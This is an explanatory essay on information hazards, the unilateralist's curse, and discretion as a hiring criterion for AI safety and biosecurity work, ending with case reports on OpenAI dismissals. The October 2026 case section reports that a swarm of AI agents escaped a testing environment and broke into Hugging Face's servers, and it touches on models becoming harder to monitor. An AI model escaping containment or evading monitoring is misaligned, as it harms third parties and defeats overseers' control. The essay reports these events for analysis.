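# Discretion with hazardous and confidential information as a requirement for sensitive AI work

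## What an information hazard is, and what discretion means

People who work on AI safety often learn things that could do harm if they spread. A biologist testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon sees its answers. A researcher trying to make a model more honest may accidentally find a way to make it more powerful. Staff at a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, know about unreleased products and unfixed flaws. Employers therefore often ask applicants for discretion, which means good judgement about what to share, with whom, when and in how much detail. Whether they are right to ask depends partly on how much damage bad judgement does, and partly on whether anyone can recognise good judgement in an applicant or teach it to a recruit.

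The usual term for this danger is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He set false information aside because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious. Under his definition, a file on a researcher's laptop can pose an information hazard before anyone has shared it or been harmed.

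An information hazard can also be trivial. One of Bostrom's examples is the spoiler, which ruins a story for someone who has not finished it. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies risks to humanity's survival, later explained that the term also covers information that harms people other than those who learn it, and that these hazards are the ones most worth worrying about. Some people mistakenly think the term covers only information that hurts whoever learns it, as a spoiler does. The group also warned against applying the label to a whole field, such as biological research. If someone suspects that a topic might be risky but has no particular harm in mind, "potential information hazard" is more accurate.

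### How information does its harm

Bostrom classified information hazards by the kind of harm they do and by the form in which the information is communicated. The forms matter most to someone deciding what to say, because they show how much a person can reveal without handing over a document.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, or where a family keeps its money and when it comes home. An idea hazard can arise from a general idea without such detail. Bostrom noted that the idea of building a bomb from a fission reaction may be all a well-prepared developer needs. Demonstrating that something is possible also makes it more likely that someone else will try it.

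An attention hazard is the harm of pointing people to a dangerous idea that was already public but little noticed. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing damage for one that works, and drawing attention to the most potent ones shortens the search. The best-known case is a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, explained the group's interest in biological weapons. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian) quotes him as saying that the enemy had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to such weapons by "repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply". This is one man's account of one decision, but such direct evidence from an adversary is rare. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives an older example. When Western powers publicly renounced germ warfare in the Geneva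 protocols, Japan took this as a sign that they thought the weapons useful, and built its own.

Trying to suppress information can have the same effect. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Two further forms are easier to miss. A template hazard arises when people copy an example, as when a firm imitates how a successful rival organises its work without seeing any of the rival's documents. A signalling hazard arises when communicating reveals something about the person who does it. In Bostrom's example, able scholars avoid a subject because it attracts cranks, so an important field lacks good researchers. (He also lists a sixth form, the evocation hazard, in which a vivid description stirs up a state of mind that dry prose would not.) Signalling also complicates secrecy, because a refusal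 to answer can itself be informative, and an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

### The hazards that people in AI safety meet

The hazard most specific to the field is the capability insight, knowledge of how to make AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build. Safety researchers come across such insights because a model that does what people want is also a more useful product. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the higher-rated ones. Researchers widely regard it as a safety technique, but it has also arguably sped up the whole field, leaving less time to deal with the risks.

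Informed people disagree about how harmful it is to speed up AI progress. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models on more data does the most to bring dangerous systems closer, and that work on finished models, such as fine-tuning, does less. It also reports a concern that slowing down now could make later progress more abrupt, because the supply of computing power would keep growing in the meantime. A researcher with a new training trick therefore has to judge both how much it would speed up progress and whether that would be harmful at the time.

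Tests for dangerous capabilities produce hazardous information by design. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that assessing some of a system's dangers requires testers to draw out what it knows about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological and nuclear harm. Both the model's answers and the finding that it can give them are sensitive, but the finding can be published without the answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models can bring people with little training in biology up to expert level or beyond on computer-based tasks, and its impact statement describes this result as an attention hazard. The researchers published it anyway, reasoning that withholding it would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to manage it. They reported aggregate results and left out anything that could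 serve as instructions.

Findings relevant to biological weapons reach AI staff through such tests and through colleagues in biosecurity. The models are now a source too. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), this year's International AI Safety Report concluded that general-purpose systems can supply detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, including help with experiments that go wrong. Nobody can write a simple list of what to withhold. Lewis and colleagues point out that a harmless-looking discovery, such as how a common drug works, could help someone design a germ that resists it, while an alarming one may do good by prompting a defence. The danger also depends on who receives the information. Sharing an easily found fact adds little risk if the adversaries are sophisticated, since they may well know it already, but it may give many unskilled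 adversaries a step they could not have managed alone.

Timing also matters, even for facts that are bound to come out. Bakerlee and Alexanian give a hypothetical example in which one weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and the world will discover it in ten years anyway. Publicising it today would lengthen the period of danger from 20 years to 30. If risk grows in proportion to time, the danger from that design would rise by half. Bakerlee and Alexanian put the increase at 2.5 percentage points, but on their own premises it is 2.5% of the original total risk, which is much smaller unless catastrophe was nearly certain to begin with. Publicising the design early would still add risk.

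Unlike biological findings, software flaws can usually be fixed. Until a flaw is fixed, a single person may be able to exploit it, whereas even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a state. Some hazards involve both software and biology. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* considers weaknesses in the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, and advises anyone who finds one to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard when demonstrating it.

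Company secrets are the most ordinary kind of information hazard. Bostrom calls them an intellectual property hazard because a firm's position weakens if a rival learns what it knows. A leak hurts the firm first, and the public may even benefit. But some of a frontier lab's most valuable secrets are capability insights, and leaking those could affect everyone. Future models may also learn any kind of hazardous information from published text, and could repeat it to people who never looked for it.

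### Hazardous and confidential are different things

Confidential information is anything that a contract, policy or promise binds someone not to share, whether or not it is dangerous. The launch date of a new chatbot, for example, is confidential but harmless to the public. An employee who reveals it breaks an obligation and may hurt the company, but does not make the world less safe.

It is just as common for information to be hazardous but not confidential. The genomes of smallpox and Ebola are in the public domain, as Bostrom observed, and no contract stops anyone from mentioning them. Research on AI agents that attack computer systems is also largely published openly, and anyone who reads it is free to pass it on. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of 54 papers on such agents, found that 57% acknowledged that the work could help attackers as well as defenders, but only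 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. It also found that 43% had not released their code, though it does not say that safety was the reason.

Compiling information can create a hazard. Bakerlee and Alexanian are comfortable with students discussing the fact that some suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders badly. They would treat a list naming those suppliers as an information hazard, even though someone might compile it without breaking any promise of confidentiality.

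Information can be both hazardous and confidential, as when a tester under a non-disclosure agreement finds an unrepaired flaw in a lab's model. The contract and the danger are then both reasons for the tester to stay silent, at least in public. But if the lab does nothing about the flaw, the people at risk may need to know about it, even though the contract still binds the tester. People can usually settle questions about confidentiality by checking a document, but they often have to use their own judgment about hazards.

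### What discretion is, and four ways to fail at it

Discretion is that judgement, and it includes recognising when something ought to be shared. Someone who never tells anyone anything keeps secrets well but shows no discretion. Lewis and colleagues propose asking how much a piece of information would help well-meaning people and how much it would help malicious ones, then looking for the form of disclosure that leaves the malicious worst off. They reject placing every decision on a line between openness and secrecy, because both can backfire. The best form of disclosure often lies somewhere between publication and silence. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes one such arrangement, in which the journal *Science* agreed to publish a study in AI and biology with its hazardous material in tiers, open to different readers on different terms. Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best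 response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge so far outweigh its harms.

Discretion also differs from obedience, because rules don't cover every hazard. American policy on dual-use research, meaning research done for a good purpose whose results could also do harm, long covered seven types of experiment on a set list of organisms. Lewis and colleagues found it easy to imagine dangerous work that would fall outside it. A scientist who only followed the rules would publish such work without considering the danger.

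Discretion has even less to do with loyalty to an employer. The traits listed in the 80,000 Hours guide to frontier labs include an ability to "follow tight security practices", as well as a willingness to question the effects of one's work and a readiness to leave. The guide also mentions whistleblowing as something employees might consider if they see serious harm. One reason for this caution is that, until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or even to admit that the agreements existed. That silence protected the company's reputation, and no information hazard required it. Bostrom also notes that secrecy policies have often served special interests, and that insiders can come to value secrets for the status they bring.

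Formal review reduces the need for individual discretion but does not remove it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous findings can become "a cover for selective opacity", in which researchers withhold whatever suits them. It proposes replacing informal discretion with a named committee that includes at least one outside expert and whose decisions others can contest. The warning is fair, and a written decision is easier to check than a private one. But a committee can rule only on what somebody brings to it. The researcher who found the result still has to recognise that it might be hazardous, and to decide what to tell colleagues before the committee rules.

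People fail at this in four ways. The simplest is carelessness, where someone shares information without deciding to, such as by leaving a document where a stranger can read it or copying the wrong person into an email. In the second, someone chooses to share but misjudges the harm. For example, the warnings that caught al-Qaeda's interest were public statements of concern, not leaks. Ordinary incentives encourage this mistake. Biology rewards sharing, as Lewis and colleagues note, and universities seldom grant scientists tenure for work they chose not to publish. One person's misjudgment can also expose a finding that everyone else who holds it has kept quiet, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

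The third is deliberate breach, in which a person knows of the duty and breaks it for money, out of resentment or from conscience. The motive should affect how the act is judged, and a breach that exposes real wrongdoing may show better judgement than silence.

The fourth failure is withholding what others need, and it attracts less notice. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralise. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, and the journal agreed. Lewis and colleagues argue that this seemingly responsible choice may have increased the risk, because it also kept the sequence from most of the groups that could have worked on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claims that the toxin was new and that existing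 antitoxins failed against it. Wider access would probably have exposed the error sooner.

Nobody writes an incident report when a colleague withholds information they should have shared, such as by not sending an email, so an employer that counts only leaks will rate its over-cautious staff as the most discreet. Someone can also be careful with passwords but poor at judging what a rival could do with a research result, so a good record of avoiding one of the four failures is weak evidence about the others.

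### Discretion as a fitness criterion

A fitness criterion is a quality that a selector uses to decide whether a person is suited to a job. It may be a threshold that excludes anyone below it, or one consideration to weigh against others. It differs from a condition of employment such as signing a confidentiality agreement, which anyone can do. It is useful only if it affects how people do the job and the selector has some way of telling who has it.

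Employers already treat discretion as a hiring criterion, at least in job adverts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* advert, with a deadline in September 2026, lists "Discretion and sound judgement" as a requirement. Candidates should be comfortable with classified constraints and capable of "sound trade-offs between openness, security, pace and scientific rigour", which comes close to the full meaning of discretion. The advert for a second post on the same team, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, is less specific, stating that the successful applicant "can operate with appropriate discretion". Both posts require two levels of government clearance, SC and the more demanding Developed Vetting, which usually requires around ten years' residence in the UK. Other jobs at the institute need no vetting.

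In its advert for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, OpenAI asks for care with hazardous information and with confidential information as separate requirements. The company seeks someone with "excellent judgment when handling sensitive biological information" to lead attempts to get dangerous biological help from its models. In a passage on criminal records, it also lists keeping its non-public information confidential among the job's duties.

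SecureBio, a non-profit that works on defences against engineered pandemics, words its requirement for discretion differently for each post. Its *Genomic Biosecurity Scientist* must be comfortable handling "confidential and sensitive biosecurity information with discretion". The *NAO Head of Biosecurity Response*, who decides whom to alert when a suspicious pathogen turns up, needs "strong judgment and discretion", especially when the situation is ambiguous and the risk serious. The requirement extends beyond scientists, since the *Director of Operations* also had to be "discreet & trustworthy".

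Careers guides also treat discretion as important, though to different degrees. In 2023, 80,000 Hours said that people who cannot follow tight security practices should probably not work at an AI lab. The 2024 revision instead listed the ability to follow such practices as a trait that makes someone a better fit. For policy work on pandemics, 80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* describes the ability to get and keep a security clearance as useful and "sometimes essential".

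Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic in July for roles meant to stop people from misusing AI, with specialisms from explosives to nuclear weapons. Adverts for such work are vague about how employers will judge discretion. The AI Security Institute uses a take-home exercise and a behavioural interview, both of which cover "judgement" in general. SecureBio relies on interviews, a work trial and two or three references. Neither names a specific test of discretion. A government clearance is a decision to trust someone with secrets, and it doesn't show how well that person will judge when to share them.

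## Theory: how one person's decision to share can settle the matter

A person can publish a secret later but cannot take it back once it is out. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, quotes one consequence in its summary of writing on information hazards: people who are unsure how dangerous something is should lean towards withholding it. Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it, so uncertainty is a reason for caution and anything that clarifies the danger is valuable. Waiting is most useful when the person can learn something in the meantime, but it also delays the people who could defend against the danger.

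### What a disclosure changes

As with the weapon design that the world would have discovered in ten years anyway, sharing often changes only when people learn something. In its simplest form, the sum therefore counts only the time that each side gains:

Value of sharing = (b × years gained by defenders) − (h × years gained by attackers)

Let b be the expected benefit of defenders having the information for one more year, and h the expected harm of attackers having it for one more year. Suppose attackers would find a weakness on their own in one year and defenders in three. Publishing today gives defenders three extra years and attackers one, so it does more good than harm if h is less than three times b. If defenders already know, publishing gains them nothing and still gives attackers an extra year. Telling defenders privately can secure most of the benefit at little risk, as long as they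 keep the information to themselves. Constant yearly rates are a simplification, since a good fix can end the harm.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain what determines how much publication helps attackers and defenders. It helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use a finding but not to have made it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight helps capable groups that had come close to finding it, computer code helps less capable ones, and a fully trained model helps those who could not afford to train their own. Publication helps defenders only if a defence exists, and the design of a uranium centrifuge, for example, does not help anyone build a better bunker.

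Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Programmers can patch a software flaw, but it is hard to stop people trusting a familiar voice, and criminals have already used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. Their analysis covers only security, so a paper that makes misuse worse might still be worth publishing for its contribution to medicine or economic growth.

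The hardest quantity to estimate is how long attackers would otherwise have waited. It is also the easiest to fudge, because a researcher who wants to publish can nearly always say that another team will do so soon. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten teams hold the same finding and each publishes because the other nine might, the prediction comes true even though all ten might have preferred silence. The estimate should still include the chance that attackers discover the finding themselves. A comment quoted by Nonlinear allows an exception when someone knows that disclosure is imminent, rather than merely possible. That seems right, since withholding a finding due out next week protects people for only a week.

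### The unilateralist's curse

Several people usually hold the same information, and any one of them can release it even if the others decide against it. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. OpenAI's precaution stopped working once people who disagreed with it published, though GPT-2 was weak by later standards and little depended on the outcome.

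Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when any one person can decide to share information, too much tends to get shared even if everyone means well. In their model, each of N people can share a piece of information. Sharing it has a true value V, which includes the effects on everybody and is negative if sharing does more harm than good. Nobody knows V, so each person estimates it with an independent random error that averages zero, and shares the information if their estimate is above zero.

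When V is negative, a person shares by mistake if their error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero. The probability of this is p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the chance that an error is no bigger than x. Everyone stays silent with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person shares is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that V, the true value of sharing, is −1 and that people's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person then shares only if they overestimate the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that five people all stay silent is 0.84^5, or 42%, so the chance that at least one shares is 58%. With twenty people, it rises to about 97%.

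In this model, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. This causes trouble even though nobody is selfish or careless and the average estimate is correct. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the person who most overestimated the prize's value, and so pays too much.

### What the arithmetic implies for choosing people

An employer who selects for good judgement is in effect trying to hire people with smaller errors. In the table, the true value stays at −1, and the standard deviation of a judge's error is 1 for an "ordinary" judge and 0.5 for a "careful" one.

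| Who holds the information | Chance that someone shares it |
|---|---|
| One ordinary judge | 16% |
| Five ordinary judges | 58% |
| Twenty ordinary judges | 97% |
| Nineteen ordinary judges and one careful one | 96% |
| Nineteen careful judges and one ordinary one | 46% |
| Twenty careful judges | 37% |
| Five careful judges | 11% |

Replacing one ordinary judge in a group of twenty with a careful one barely lowers the risk that someone shares, because the other nineteen can still make that mistake. But once only one ordinary judge is left, replacing that judge cuts the risk from 46% to 37%. One ordinary judge is about as likely to share as a team of seven or eight careful ones. Testing only senior scientists for discretion would therefore do little if assistants, contractors and operations staff could read the same files.

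Twenty careful judges are also more likely to let the information out than two ordinary ones, who have a 29% chance of doing so. Restricting access can therefore protect the information as much as careful hiring does, and an employer can do both.

Better judgement helps most with information that is clearly harmful. If the true value is −2, at least one of twenty ordinary judges releases it 37% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time for twenty careful judges. If the value is only −0.2, someone in either group is almost certain to share it, but the harm is small. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of how often AI companies leak. They show how much an employer could benefit from finding people whose errors are half as large. Checks on loyalty or motive would not lower these rates, because everyone in the model already has good intentions.

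### Whether people correct for it

A sensible person in this position would allow for the possibility that they are the optimist. Experiments suggest that people often fail to do this, at least in unfamiliar games. In one game, a buyer bids for a company whose value only the seller knows. The seller accepts only bids that cover that value, so acceptance is a bad sign about what the company is worth. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) revisits a version by Holt and Sherman in which the rational bid was 3.00 and a buyer who missed the bad sign would bid 3.56. People bid even more. In another version, the rational bid was 1.00 and a buyer who missed the sign would bid 0.81, but people bid even less.

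People do better when the problem is easier to see. Restating a simple version as an explicit choice between lotteries removed most of the overbidding. Experience may also help. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study of federal auctions in which firms' bids were impressively rational.

The most direct test is *It Only Takes One* (Joshua Lewis, Carter Allen and colleagues, 2024), which opens with the example of the team that synthesised horsepox and published its genome. The paper reports eight experiments on people who shared a goal but had different information. Baldava's *Unilateralist* reconstructs one of these experiments as a computer simulation. In it, a prize lies in one of two boxes, and each group member gets a private hint with a known chance of being right, from 51% to 100%. The group opens box A unless at least one member insists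 on box B.

In Baldava's fit to the data, people in groups of three insisted on box B once they were about 76% sure, close to the best rule for that group size. People in groups of twenty also acted at about 76%, when they should have waited until they were about 94% sure. If all twenty follow the 76% rule, the group wrongly opens box B in 71% of the rounds in which the prize is in A. With a 94% rule, that falls to 8%, and the group still opens box B in about 95% of the rounds in which it should. Raising the prize from one cent to one dollar made people only slightly more cautious. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from a student's approximation of an experiment played for small sums, but the overall pattern, that people hardly adjusted for the number of others who could act, is more informative.

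### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe several ways to follow it. In the worked example with five ordinary judges, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 58% to about 1% if the five act on the average of their estimates, to 3% if they take a majority vote, and to 16% if they leave the decision to one member, chosen for any reason at all (the paper's example is the tallest). Members can still disagree with the outcome, provided they comply with it.

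People can defer to laws or customs that already assign the decision to someone. If there are none, they can set up a procedure, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on guidelines.

All of this requires people to talk to each other, which may itself leak hazardous information. People who hold the information also may not know who else has it. Someone in that position can imagine how the others would vote and act on the result, or can require a higher estimate of the value of sharing before going ahead. If the true values and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0 for a person acting alone, 0.54 for each of two people and 1 for each of four.

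This kind of caution can substitute for accuracy. In the worked example, twenty ordinary judges who share only when their estimate is above 1 release the information 37% of the time, as often as twenty careful judges with no such rule. But the rule can also prevent sharing that would do good. If sharing has a true value of +1 and only one person knows the secret, an ordinary judge with the rule stays silent half the time, compared with 2% for a careful judge without it. To use the rule well, a person needs some idea of how many others could share, which is hard to know from inside one team.

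Perfect reasoning does not solve the problem either. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* considers researchers who each have an impression of whether a paper would do good, and who cannot confer. Each researcher's choice matters only if everyone else stays silent. If the others follow their own impressions, their silence means that they all think the paper harmful, so a rational researcher should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons like this, silence no longer indicates what the others think, and each researcher has only their own impression to go on. Those with a favourable impression should therefore publish only some of the time, with a probability of about 15% if there are fifteen researchers whose impressions are right 75% of the time.

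With those numbers, and if good and bad papers are equally likely, researchers who follow their impressions get the outcome wrong 49% of the time. Rational researchers get it wrong about 30% of the time, which is worse than letting any one of them decide alone. A majority vote is wrong less than 2% of the time. A person with good judgement therefore does much more good by consulting colleagues than by reasoning well in private, and an employer could reasonably look for a willingness to consult.

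### Objections

Groups are sometimes wrong, and a rule of deferring to them protects their mistakes. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have given way to the Catholic Church. Hornbein (2020) made a general case from such examples in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*. He argued that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of losing funding or promotion, and that one more reason to defer would slow progress of every kind. His heroes include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of nuclear attack to be a false alarm.

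Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember than failed ones. They also accept that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference, but they suspect that deference is less excessive in science now that it rewards originality and being first. The reply is plausible, though nobody has counted the cases on either side. Hornbein grants that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution. He thinks people understand those dangers well and that well-meaning individuals add little to them, a view that is harder to accept after the horsepox paper.

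Colleagues' errors are seldom independent, because they read the same papers and may take their views from the same respected person. This weakens the curse. If the errors of the twenty ordinary judges have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a mistaken release drops from 97% to about 65%, and if they all make the same error it is 16%, as for one person. But correlation also makes voting a weaker remedy, because a vote among people who share a mistake confirms it. A commenter on Hornbein's post imagined a community where most people get their opinion on a subject from one guru, so anything the guru favours looks like the will of the majority, even if everyone who thinks independently disagrees. Bostrom and colleagues note that majority voting can work when errors are somewhat correlated, but an employer who wants informative votes still has a reason to include people from outside the team's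 usual circle.

The bias reverses when each person can block sharing instead of being able to share alone. If sharing has a true value of +1 and any of five ordinary reviewers can veto it, at least one will block this useful disclosure 58% of the time. With twenty reviewers, the figure is 97%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of the permanent members of the UN Security Council, any of which can stop a resolution. A lab that publishes safety findings only with every reviewer's consent will therefore suppress too many. It may still leak too much, since any reviewer can talk to a journalist. A majority vote avoids the bias towards silence, but someone can still ignore the result and share the information.

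Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the mathematics but doubted how often the curse matters, because many institutions already catch individual errors. For example, a researcher whose software flags a possible malaria drug should pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because later trials will test for them. In his view, the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing: with small chances of extreme harm, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. He put future AI in all three groups. By the same reasoning, lab staff need less private caution if they have a trusted channel for sensitive findings.

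It can also be unclear whose opinion should count. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. The officials cleared to read them would presumably have voted against the leak. The American public might have voted for it, but people could not judge documents they had not seen, and the dispute was over whether to show them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew the contents. An employee who finds that a lab is hiding a danger could imagine how the people at risk would vote, but someone who already wants to leak may find it easy to imagine a majority in favour.

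## Case reports: dismissals at OpenAI over sensitive information

OpenAI has twice dismissed people who worked on AI safety after accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. It dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, and Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Aschenbrenner and the three people dismissed in 2026 have publicly given their accounts, but OpenAI, which holds the records, has published few details in either case.

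### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, April 2024

The Information, a technology news site, first reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov for alleged leaking, citing one person with knowledge of the matter. It was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. Silicon UK, citing the same report, said the firings followed an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team.

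Five months before Aschenbrenner's dismissal, OpenAI's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner was also one of the few employees who did not sign a letter calling for Altman's return. The company may therefore have had a motive for dismissing him other than the leak, but this does not show that it acted on it.

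Aschenbrenner gave his account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he had written a document about safety and security measures and shared it outside the company. He said he removed the sensitive information before sending it to three researchers for comment, and that sharing it this way was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) by 2027 or 2028. He replied that OpenAI had already published its aim of solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, within four years.

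The reply is good but incomplete. OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, and four years from then is 2027, so an outsider could easily have guessed the date. But a public research target is not the company's own forecast of when AGI will arrive, and an outsider can use an internal document to confirm a guess. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone could have used that line to do harm.

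Aschenbrenner says that a second document contributed more to his firing. This was a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its algorithmic secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, and he says most of them found it helpful. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. He says this angered the company's leadership and that human resources gave him a formal warning for it. When OpenAI fired him several months later, he says, it told him that without the memo he would have received only another warning.

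*OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, gives further details from the interview. OpenAI's investigators went through Aschenbrenner's communications and singled out the document about six months after he had shared it. They called him unforthcoming because he could not remember who had received it. The company also objected that he had told a think tank and a friend that AGI would probably become a government project. Aschenbrenner said such conversations were normal at OpenAI, and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this. He was close to receiving equity worth nearly a million dollars but turned it down because OpenAI wanted him to sign exit documents in return. thezvi concluded that, if the story is true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext, but noted that only one side had told it.

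OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment. The next month, a spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She added that OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security. The company's account of the memo contradicts Aschenbrenner's.

OpenAI could also defend its position on the shared document even if Aschenbrenner's account is accurate. An employee who removes what seems sensitive from a draft and sends it out has decided alone what the company needs to protect. If that employee cannot say who received the draft, the company will find it harder to contain a mistake. But the document was a Google Doc, so OpenAI could have looked up whom Aschenbrenner had shared it with. A company might reasonably reprimand someone for such a lapse, but dismissal seems harsh unless OpenAI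 had other reasons for it.

Neither OpenAI nor Izmailov has said publicly what he allegedly shared, with whom or why, so his dismissal gives outsiders no useful evidence about his discretion, although press reports usually mention the two men together.

### Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026

The second episode followed a security incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests labs' models or reviews their incidents. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records. METR published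 its findings in late August.

Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026).

Meanwhile, OpenAI was dealing with a leak. On 1 September The Information reported on a secret technique behind the company's Astra model, which had raised concerns that its newest models would be harder to monitor. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs of bad behaviour. Korbak and Balesni both worked on preserving researchers' ability to do this, which the field calls monitorability. Less than two weeks after the article, Altman publicly promised to give outside evaluators more access to the company.

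News of the dismissals came out on 1 October. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had accused the three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

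Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they also posted online. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied being The Information's source and said they did not know who was. They pointed out that the article had damaged their own effort to get AI companies to agree limits on models that nobody can monitor. This is a plausible reason for them not to have leaked to The Information, though it does not prove that they didn't.

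The letter and the posts that accompanied it describe three rather different situations.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. According to his posts, the company told him this only in conversation, without specifying what he had said or when, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says he did his best to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood, and that close contact with the investigators was essential to building trust.

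Balesni says that on his exit call OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies ever sharing any. According to the letter, he was working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep models monitorable, and board members and senior executives knew about this work. The letter says he "checked in with his reporting line" throughout and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

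Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. Messages from her inbox and the executive's appeared together without any sign of whose they were, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

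OpenAI rejected their account. In a statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. The research leader also praised the three's contributions to safety and agreed with their recommendations, including letting outside auditors work inside the company.

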